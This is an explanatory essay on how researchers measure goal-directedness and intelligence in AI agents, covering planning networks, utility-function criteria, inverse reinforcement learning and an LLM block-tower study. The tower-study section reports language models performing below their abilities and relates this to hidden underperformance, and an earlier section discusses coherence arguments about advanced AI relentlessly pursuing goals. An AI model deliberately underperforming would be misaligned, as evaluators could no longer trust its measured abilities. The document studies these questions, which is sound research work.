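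On hard levels, plans were less accurate when a circle began than at comparable moments without one, with F1 scores of 51 and 68 per cent respectively (100 per cent is perfect). Plans also improved faster during circles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60, and grew longer more quickly. These comparisons match moments by how far into the level they occur, but not by plan quality. Poor plans have more room to improve, so the faster improvement might have little to do with the circles.

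Experiments that changed the network's situation provide stronger evidence. In one, the researchers showed the network the opening position six times before letting it move, which gave it time to compute without walking. About 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. In another, they waited until the network was about to walk in a circle and gave it the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, about the length of a typical solution. Thinking steps could not have replaced the circles so well if the network had been circling to reach a better position or to look at something.

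The researchers also trained new versions of the network that could stand still, at a penalty that ranged from half the penalty for a move to the full amount. The network stood still more often when the penalty for doing so was lower, but the total number of steps it spent standing still or circling stayed roughly constant. It was standing still at moments when it would otherwise have circled, and to an observer it would have looked briefly like a crashed program.

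Later studies explain what the network does with the time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a separately trained network of the same design and found that it forms plans internally and revises them when a route turns out to be blocked. Editing the plans changes the network's behaviour. The network began to form these plans at the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra thinking time.

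Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the original network to work out part of the mechanism. Much of the network's memory consists of grids that match the squares of the warehouse. High values in a grid mark squares from which a box or the player will move in a certain direction. The network builds routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. Erasing what the 59 grids involved in planning had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

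This mechanism helps to explain why extra time improves the network's plan. The network performs only three rounds of computation per step, and long routes need many extensions and corrections, so a few steps of circling can let it finish a route that would otherwise be half planned. Researchers disagree somewhat about how closely this resembles deliberate search. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to a search from both ends at once. The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares complete plans and picks the best, although it reported little confidence in that negative result.

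Not all of the network's circles serve this purpose. Once it has made a level impossible to solve, it also walks in circles until time runs out. The early circles end after a few steps, but someone watching a few seconds of video could easily mistake one kind for the other. Some early circles also seem accidental. Plans sometimes improve no faster during a circle than at other times, so even with the probe the researchers could not always tell whether a circle had a purpose.

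## Is optimising some utility function enough to count as intelligent?

One proposal in the 2012 exchange about the meditating superintelligence was to count an agent as intelligent if it optimises some utility function, no matter which, in many environments. The tester then doesn't have to decide what counts as success. But taken literally, the proposal would count everything as intelligent, including a stone.

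### A utility function for every policy

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple recipe for describing any policy as a perfect optimiser. The utility function gives the agent a point whenever it does what the policy prescribes:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives the agent a point at each step where it follows that policy. Any policy that departs from it earns less. Suppose an agent chooses ten times whether to press a button, and the function gives it a point each time it does nothing. Never pressing the button earns ten points, and pressing it once earns nine. A stone therefore optimises this utility function perfectly. Testing the stone in more environments makes no difference, because the function covers every history that any environment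 could produce.

Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table. Each maximises some utility function, but few people would say that any of them has a goal.

Shah was criticising an argument about dangerous AI. It starts from coherence arguments, which show that an agent whose preferences break certain rules will sometimes lose out by its own standards. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap, can spend three pennies and end up with the drink they started with. A superintelligence should avoid such losses, so it should look like an agent that maximises expected utility. Many people inferred that it would pursue some goal relentlessly. Shah accepts that a superintelligence would look like a maximiser but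 points out that a twitching robot does too, so looking like a maximiser doesn't show that an agent has goals.

The same point had come up ten years earlier, in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A commenter called Roko imagined a program that switches a world between two states for ever, and offered it as an agent that maximises nothing. Another commenter, Shane, suggested a utility function that gives 1 to alternation and 0 to everything else. Roko replied that the function should depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, because every agent trivially maximises some function of whole histories.

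Roko's restriction excludes the alternating program but not the stone, because anything that stays in one state maximises the function that gives 1 to that state and 0 to all others. Roko's own example of a genuine maximiser was a program that puts the world into state A and then stops. The restriction also excludes some reasonable goals. Another commenter noted that someone who values pleasure cares about a process that takes time, not about the state of the world at a single moment.

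### Replies to Shah

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) reconstructs Shah's argument from two premises: all behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The conclusion is that maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment calls this argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

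That connection might come from a pressure that acts over time. Grace (2021) defends a version of this view in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) summarises it, an agent with inconsistent preferences tends to lose things it values, which puts some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent and arguably more goal-directed. This is plausible for an agent that already wants something, a condition AI Impacts includes. But it doesn't help a tester assess an inactive agent, because the pressure has no effect on an agent that values nothing, and a meditator that values only stillness is already coherent.

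Another reply is that nobody could build most of the policies that make the recipe look absurd. A random table for the ten button choices has 1,023 entries, but one for thirty choices has more than a billion. Any real machine that runs for long must have a policy with a much shorter description than such a table, and a goal might supply that description. Shah partly agrees. He expects an agent with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

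Allowing only simple utility functions would exclude the random table but not the stone, because "one point for every step without an action" is about as simple as a utility function can be. A successful criterion must also require that the goal achieve or explain something that would otherwise be surprising.

### How unlikely was the result?

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) scores an agent by how small a target it hits. The tester needs to know which outcomes the agent prefers to which, and needs a way of measuring the set of possible outcomes. The score, in bits, is

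optimisation power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An agent that gets its second choice out of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good by its preferences. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that it is unclear what a million random tries would mean here. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does not act or takes some default action.

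An inactive agent's score depends on which of these two versions we use. Suppose a stone lies at one of a million possible spots on a floor, and we assume its goal is to be exactly there. If all spots count equally, the stone scores 19.9 bits. If we instead weight each spot by how likely the stone would be to lie there if nothing acted, its current spot has probability 1, and it scores zero. This default distribution still gives a high score to an agent that must act to stay in place, such as a boat holding its position in a strong current, which would drift downstream without its engine.

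When chance affects the outcome, an inactive agent sometimes scores bits by luck. But it gets a score of 10 bits only about once in 1,024 times, and whatever its preferences, its average score under the default distribution cannot exceed about 1.44 bits.

The measure also requires the tester to know the agent's preferences. If someone flips a coin thirty times, the resulting string had a probability of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly that string would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that assuming a mind is justified only if it shortens the total description, including the description of what the mind wants and how powerful it is. Naming the coin string as the target takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so adding the claim that there is a mind makes the total longer.

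Yudkowsky adds that an agent counts as intelligent only if we can't describe its behaviour better without referring to a mind. If a coin always comes up heads, there is no point in saying that it wants to. Describing a process by its goals is most useful when we can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there, as when we expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner without knowing the moves. An agent that never acts has no steps to predict. "It never acts" describes its behaviour completely, so saying that it wants never to act and succeeds gives no further information.

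One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was reluctant to credit much optimisation power to someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home. The commenter also imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one producing the best possible world and the other a taco. The first scores vastly more bits because the measure depends on how rare the result is, not on how hard it was to get.

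A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a statistical objection that matters more for inactive agents. If we knew that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits would be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 times. How we should interpret a low score therefore depends on what we expect optimisers to do. A low score is strong evidence against a mind that wants to rearrange the room, but it is no evidence against one that likes the room as it is.

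### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison between a goal and a mechanism into a calculation. It starts from Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict a thing from its physical workings, or take the intentional stance and predict it as if it acted rationally on beliefs and desires.

A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a goal, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "it starts heating when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a neural network that plays the board game Go well, a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

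Orseau and colleagues consider many possible devices, which map inputs directly to outputs, and many possible agents, which choose good actions for some goal but sometimes make mistakes. They start with even odds between the two classes and update them by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the average probability that the candidate agents give to the observed behaviour, and D is the corresponding average for the devices.

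They tried this on an object that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent had the goal of reaching one balloon. The candidate devices chose their next move from their last move and the type of cell in front of them. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 250 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were more than 900 to one in favour of an agent. An object that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, with odds of nearly 100,000 to one, because the balloon was so hard to reach.

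The result depends on which agents the tester considers. In one example, an object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device when every candidate agent had a single fixed goal, but like an agent once the researchers allowed the candidates' goals to change.

The object in these experiments had no action for standing still, but the formulas also cover objects that do. Suppose such an object stands still for 20 steps in unchanging surroundings. If the only candidate goals are the balloons, the device explanation fits the behaviour far better, because an agent that wanted a balloon would have had to make a mistake at every step.

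Suppose we add stillness as a fifth goal with the same weight as the others. The record then has a probability of 1 in 105 if the object is an agent and 1 in 10,626 if it is a device. The odds are about 100 to one that the object is an agent, even though a stone would produce the same record. This happens because the device hypothesis favours none of the five actions in advance, whereas the goal of stillness picks out one from the beginning. If we also add a device that never moves, most of the agent hypothesis's advantage disappears, and further stillness hardly changes the odds. An inactive object is then a borderline case like the thermostat.

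A different problem arises if the devices include every computable device, with shorter programs given more weight, an option Orseau and colleagues consider. A program can contain a planner and a goal, so every agent can also be described as a device, with a description longer by the length of the planner. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed a fixed limit, however long the tester watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for slow computation. Agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so this can make nearly everything look like an agent. To offset this, they propose a larger penalty for complicated goals.

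### Success that no simple policy can match

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a definition that treats inactivity more consistently. It measures a quantity g, which she calls goal-directed intelligence, and it requires success that is hard to achieve by simple means. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

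K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ) + g

K is description complexity, in bits. D(ζ) is the number of bits by which the prior departs from a standard one that favours simple environments. In words, anything that matches the agent's success must be at least g bits more complex than the agent's goal and beliefs together.

The policy being measured always does as well as itself, so it is one of its own competitors. Putting it in place of π′ and rearranging gives

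g ≤ K(π) − K(U) − D(ζ) ≤ K(π)

A policy's g can therefore never exceed its own complexity. The program for doing nothing is a few bits long in any ordinary language, so the do-nothing policy has almost no goal-directed intelligence, whatever goal and beliefs we attribute to it. Shah's recipe fails too, because a utility function that rewards exactly what a complicated policy does is about as complicated as the policy, and subtracting its complexity from the policy's leaves roughly nothing.

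An agent that has done nothing so far may still have a high g. Suppose it leaves the button alone unless the lamp flashes a chess position in code, and then uses the button to send the best move, also in code. Its full policy includes a chess player, even though it has so far behaved like a stone. However, a complicated policy isn't enough for a high g. A random table is extremely complicated, but its entries generally don't serve any simple goal.

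Measuring only program length would underrate the chess player, because a short program could play perfectly by searching through every possible game. Kosoy therefore gives a version that also counts computing time and memory. In this version, searching through n bits of possibilities adds roughly as much to the total as storing n bits. If an exhaustive search takes 10^120 steps, an often-quoted estimate of the number of possible chess games, its computing time adds around 400 bits, so the player's g could be a few hundred bits. Doing nothing requires almost no time or memory, so its g stays close to zero.

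Kosoy at first thought that description length alone could not work, since "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is a short description. She later noticed that it can work for an agent that must learn about an unknown environment. The standard prior covers all computable environments but is not itself computable, and there may be no program that can match the best policy for it.

Changing the programming language changes g by at most a constant, though that constant could be large compared with the g of an agent with a modest g. Universal intelligence is much more sensitive to the choice of language, since a dogmatic prior can give an idle policy a nearly maximal score.

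A tester can use the bound to show that a machine's g is low by finding a short, fast program that reproduces everything the machine would do. Showing that g is high is much harder, because the tester must rule out every simpler policy that does as well. A record of inactivity alone is not enough to show that g is either low or high.

### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also build on Dennett. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the improvement over random guessing that we get by assuming that the agent pursues a certain goal. To calculate it, we go through these steps:

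1. Choose a utility function and work out which levels of expected utility are possible.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that reaches it, so that we assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence.
3. Pick the one of these policies that best predicts what the agent does.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's actions, and subtract the same figure for uniform guessing.

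In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, so its average log probability is −0.50, while giving each direction equal probability yields −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

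MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy gets the maximum score if it is the only optimal policy for the utility function. This is awkward because even a stone, which does nothing, can get that score. If the candidate goals include leaving the button alone in each of ten choices, the do-nothing policy is the only optimal one for that goal, so it scores 10 × 0.69, or 6.9, the maximum for ten such choices.

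The do-nothing policy scores 6.9 for the goal of stillness. It gets the same score for the goal of pressing the button as often as possible, because it is the only policy that does as badly as possible at that goal. MacDermott and colleagues regard consistent failure as evidence that the result was not an accident, much as Alexander and Hutter do when they ignore the sign of a score. MacDermott and colleagues mention that scores for failure could be made negative, in which case the do-nothing policy would score −6.9 for pressing and still score 6.9 for stillness.

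One defence against empty utility functions is to define the goal only by the effects of the agent's actions, leaving out the actions themselves. This works when the same action has different effects at different times. Suppose the cheese is on the left half the time and a mouse always goes left. No assumption about how much the mouse likes or dislikes cheese predicts its moves better than guessing, so it scores zero. But if the tester includes the mouse's final position among the possible goals, the same mouse gets the maximum score. Doing nothing can also still count as pursuing a goal, because a button left untouched is an effect.

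The experiments used a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge. As an agent's moves were made more random, its score fell towards zero. In another experiment, the agent remained optimal but the goal was enlarged from one square to four, and the agent's score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When more policies can achieve a goal, achieving it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. Never touching the button takes no skill, but it counts as a demanding goal under this measure because only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices achieves it.

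MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. They suggest treating it as the evidence that those variables provide, so a low score may only mean that the tester didn't think of the right goal. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the same environment.

### Measuring effort against ability

A clumsy mouse that tries hard gets a lower score on this measure than a skilled one, so the score mixes motive with ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

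GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10 per cent, so a careful model would average several.

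In a separate task, the researchers asked a model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size on every block and chose the two that seemed tallest. Two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 centimetres. If the simulated builder averaged 17 and the model 16, the model's score would be (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

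Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which tested whether a model would think through the possible arrangements. In a third task, the model also had to build the towers while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. A fourth task combined all of this with measuring. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

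Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

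Everitt and colleagues considered whether the models simply got worse as the conversation grew longer. When they led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the results were generally better than when the models managed the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement the model performed well below its abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

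The study gives good evidence that a model's score can understate its ability even when nobody suspects it of hiding anything. But the method relies on the model trying harder at the small tasks than at the large one. A model that was just as careless when measuring was its only task would seem to be using all of a small ability, so it would score 1. A model that did nothing in either setting would give the researchers no estimate of its ability. They also excluded runs in which a model hadn't finished after a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100, so a completely inactive model would not have appeared in the results.

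The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early may be pursuing the goal of finishing promptly quite consistently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent's abilities and behaviour, then used probes to check whether its internal activity contained information relevant to the goal.

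### What the tester has to supply

The repairs differ in how they treat an agent that would not act under any circumstances, and in what the tester must know or assume.

| Criterion | Result for an agent that never acts | What the tester has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Optimises some utility function | Passes perfectly | Nothing |
| Optimisation power | 0 bits if the default is inaction and chance plays no part | The agent's preferences and a default distribution |
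| Agent or device | Depends on whether stillness is a candidate goal and "never moves" a candidate device | Both sets of candidates and their weights |
| Kosoy's g | Close to 0 | The complete policy |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Anything from 0 to the maximum | The possible goals and a way to run other policies |
| Effort relative to ability | No result | Smaller tasks at which the agent tries |

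Kosoy's g repairs the original proposal best, because it excludes the stone without limiting which goals an agent may have. Optimisation power also excludes the stone if the tester chooses the right default. The other measures can be informative about agents that act, but a tester who allows stillness as a goal can't rely on them to reject a stone.

A definition that excludes the stone can also exclude agents that seem intelligent. Shah describes an agent that has an accurate internal model of the future but never uses it to choose an action. He thinks that such an agent is possible in principle and seems intelligent. If it always keeps still, it has the same policy as a stone, and because g depends only on the policy, both get a value close to zero. The same is true of a meditating superintelligence that nothing could persuade to move. Kosoy's definition is still a reasonable account of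 goal-directed intelligence, but a g close to zero does not prove that an agent has no ability.

A meditator that would stop meditating under some conditions may have a very high g, and a tester who finds one of those conditions can start to see evidence of it.

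## Finding the goal by changing the environment

A tester can change a motionless agent's surroundings to find out what would make it act. The agent's reactions may also reveal its goal, which is almost never clear from its behaviour in a single setting.

### One setting, many goals

Researchers call the task of working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for an agent that behaves optimally in a known environment. They asked which reward functions would make the agent's policy the best one available. A reward function fits a policy π if, in every state, the action that π takes is worth at least as much as any other:

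Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

Q(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. If every reward is zero, both sides of the condition are zero, so it holds for any policy. Running through a maze and sitting in a corner are then both optimal.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard some of this ambiguity as harmless. Four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as four states with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as counting wages in cents instead of dollars makes no difference. A harder problem is that no number of experiments can rule out zero reward in every state, because an agent that doesn't care what happens may behave exactly like one that does. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to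 find the right rewards only if the agent prefers some states to others.

This matters little when the agent is active, since an indifferent agent is unlikely to find the shortest path through one maze after another. It matters much more when the agent does nothing, because indifference is then one of the obvious explanations.

Other ambiguities depend on the setting. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent always takes a shortest path to square x of a maze. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through it when this adds no extra steps. A tester can find out which by moving the walls. In one of the new mazes, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth, as in Amin and Singh's later experiments, the agent would choose a 4-step trip to y over an 11-step trip to x only if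 y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of what x is worth.

### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh first consider a tester who can make any action lead to any state and sees what the agent would do in every state. Suppose there are 1,000 states. The tester groups them in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choices show which state in each pair it likes at least as much as the other, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Ten experiments identify the best state, and ten more identify the worst.

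In each remaining state, the tester then lets the agent choose between staying for good and taking a lottery that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. If the agent starts to prefer the lottery when the chance of the best state passes 70 per cent, its current state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester can halve the range of possible values for all the states at once, and ten halvings give each value to within about 0.001. About thirty well-chosen environments are therefore enough to measure how much the agent values each of a thousand states.

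Real testers have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated a tester who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They measured each method by its largest error on any square. The best single-maze method had an error of more than 5. After 25 mazes with randomly placed walls, the error was 0.97 at best. When the tester chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the error after 25 mazes was 0.27.

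The 2012 proposal to put an agent in "a variety of environments" was sound but incomplete, because some environments reveal far more about its goal than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same kinds of square but different layouts. A reward function inferred from behaviour in one grid also works in the other, but the reverse is not true.

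More observations of the same setting do not remove this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes what remains unknown even when a tester has perfect data on an agent that usually picks the better action. Roughly, the tester cannot tell whether the agent's reward includes a bonus for entering a state that is subtracted again when it leaves, because such a bonus does not change its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that a tester can resolve the ambiguity for such agents by observing them in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about future rewards.

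### A goal or its opposite

All these results rely on the assumption that the tester knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. The tester sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

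Suppose an agent switches on the lamp whenever a room is dark. At least four pairs of planner and reward function explain this:

- It wants light and takes the best action for getting it.
- It wants darkness and always takes the worst action for getting it.
- It follows a fixed list of responses and would do so whatever it wanted.
- At each moment it wants only to perform the very action that it performs.

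Moving an agent to new rooms cannot show whether it rationally seeks light or prefers darkness but always chooses the action that serves that preference worst. Reversing both the reward and the planner (the process that turns the reward into actions) leaves every action unchanged. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy.

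We might hope that the sensible explanation is at least the simplest, but their argument suggests otherwise:

1. A planner and a reward function that fit a policy are together enough to generate it, so their joint description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
2. Given the policy, it takes only a few more bits to describe a planner that always produces it and a reward that is always zero.
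3. This empty explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Reversing the signs of a sensible explanation also takes only a few bits, so we can't use simplicity to choose between a goal and its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is probably much longer than the empty one. It would have to include, for example, how strongly the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They support the conjecture with the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality.

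They conclude that a tester needs what they call normative assumptions, or assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue it. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

The result is a smaller problem for testing intelligence than for serving someone's wishes. An assistant that mistakes a love of darkness for a love of light will do the opposite of what its owner wants. But a tester who gets an agent's goal backwards can still be right about its ability, because reliably picking the worst action by its own standards takes skill, as minimising reward does. The fixed list is a bigger problem for the tester, because it would mean the behaviour comes from something like Block's machine, which does no reasoning.

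Practical methods supply the missing assumptions in different ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) specifies in advance how far from optimal each observed agent may be. Each agent's behaviour then excludes some reward functions, and more data can only shrink the set that remains. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) learns from examples how an actor behaves when pursuing each of several candidate goals, so the actor's habitual mistakes help identify its goal. On data from systematically biased actors, this raised the F1 score for recognising goals by more than 50 percentage points. But both methods need behaviour to learn from, and the only behaviour observed in a machine that has never moved is staying still.

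### Disturbing the agent

A tester can also interfere with the outcome and see whether the agent still brings it about. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even when something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program continues from the new number and still arrives at the same answer.

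A satellite fails this test because it stays in its new orbit if something knocks it off course. A rock on a beach also fails the test because, although it remains in one piece, it doesn't return to that condition from a wider range of states. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power depends on how improbable the result was, whereas Flint looks at whether the system would reach it again after a disturbance.

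A ball in a valley passes this test, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree. If we build a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The robot's goal is also easier to alter. A tiny change to its memory could make it take the ball to the top of the hill, while no comparably small change to the ball would make it roll uphill.

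Passing the test is not enough to show intelligence. A tree passes because it keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch, but Flint counts it as an optimising system and not as an agent with goals. Overcoming many kinds of obstacles is better evidence, especially if they are new to the system.

Failing the test is only weak evidence that an agent is inert. Flint mentions that if he moves his sleeping dog by a few inches, the dog still gets to the water bowl when it wakes up. An observer who left after a minute would have seen the dog stay wherever Flint put it, as a stone would. A motionless agent may also ignore a push because it doesn't mind where it is. The tester has to disturb something the agent cares about and then wait long enough for a reaction.

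### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an experimental definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as an engineer could, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

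In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, and a mouse that chooses left gets it 30 per cent of the time.

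The tester now changes one thing at a time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice each change. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should start going left. If the cheese stays on the right but the mouse now slips to the opposite side three times in four, it should also go left, to end up on the right. A mouse that prefers its right-hand side would keep going right in both cases.

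Further changes show which effects the mouse cares about for their own sake. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice once the tester gives it cheese wherever it ends up, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If the mouse still reacts to the location of the cheese when its choice no longer affects where it goes, it is not reacting for the sake of the effects. A thermometer fails this test because its reading falls in a cold room whether or not the reading has any consequences.

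*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports an experiment with ambiguous results. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved around a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Perhaps the model attached a little value to keys, or perhaps its only goal was to reach the square and it overestimated how useful keys were. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises here because the behaviour fits both explanations. The researchers also doubt that Amin and Singh's assumptions, such as optimal behaviour, hold for agents built on language models.

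Kenton and colleagues' definition requires that an agent can learn about the change. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. A program that stops learning after training is generally not an agent by this definition, although the training process is, which seems odd if the program is skilful. But a language model whose training has ended can often adapt when a user tells it that a tool now works differently, and it then meets the definition.

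An agent whose goal is never to act doesn't adapt to changes in what its actions would do, because it wouldn't take them anyway. The definition therefore puts it in the same category as the rock in the pipe. If the machine keeps still because someone told it to, the person and the machine together may still count as an agent, since the person would have given a different instruction in different circumstances. We can learn something about the person's goals from this, but not about the machine's ability.

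### What success at many goals proves

A tester can also keep the environment fixed and change the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. They define this world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

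Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent may fail sometimes, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate that we can extract from the agent's policy, then

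|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is one half and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, the estimate is within 0.11 of the truth. With goals of 5,001 steps, it is within 0.011. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the estimate at 5,001 steps is within about 0.03. Long plans require accurate knowledge because small errors about each step add up.

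In the proof, the tester extracts this knowledge by offering the agent choices. Suppose a worn lamp switch works only some of the time. The tester asks a robot to press it 100 times and to aim for the switch to work either at most k times or more than k times. The robot shows its choice by first stepping left or right. A competent robot picks the more likely result. If it aims for "more than k" when k is 69 but "at most k" when k is 70, the tester can infer that the switch works about 70 per cent of the time, without touching it.

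Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can achieve its goals perfectly without its policy containing any information about the transition probabilities.

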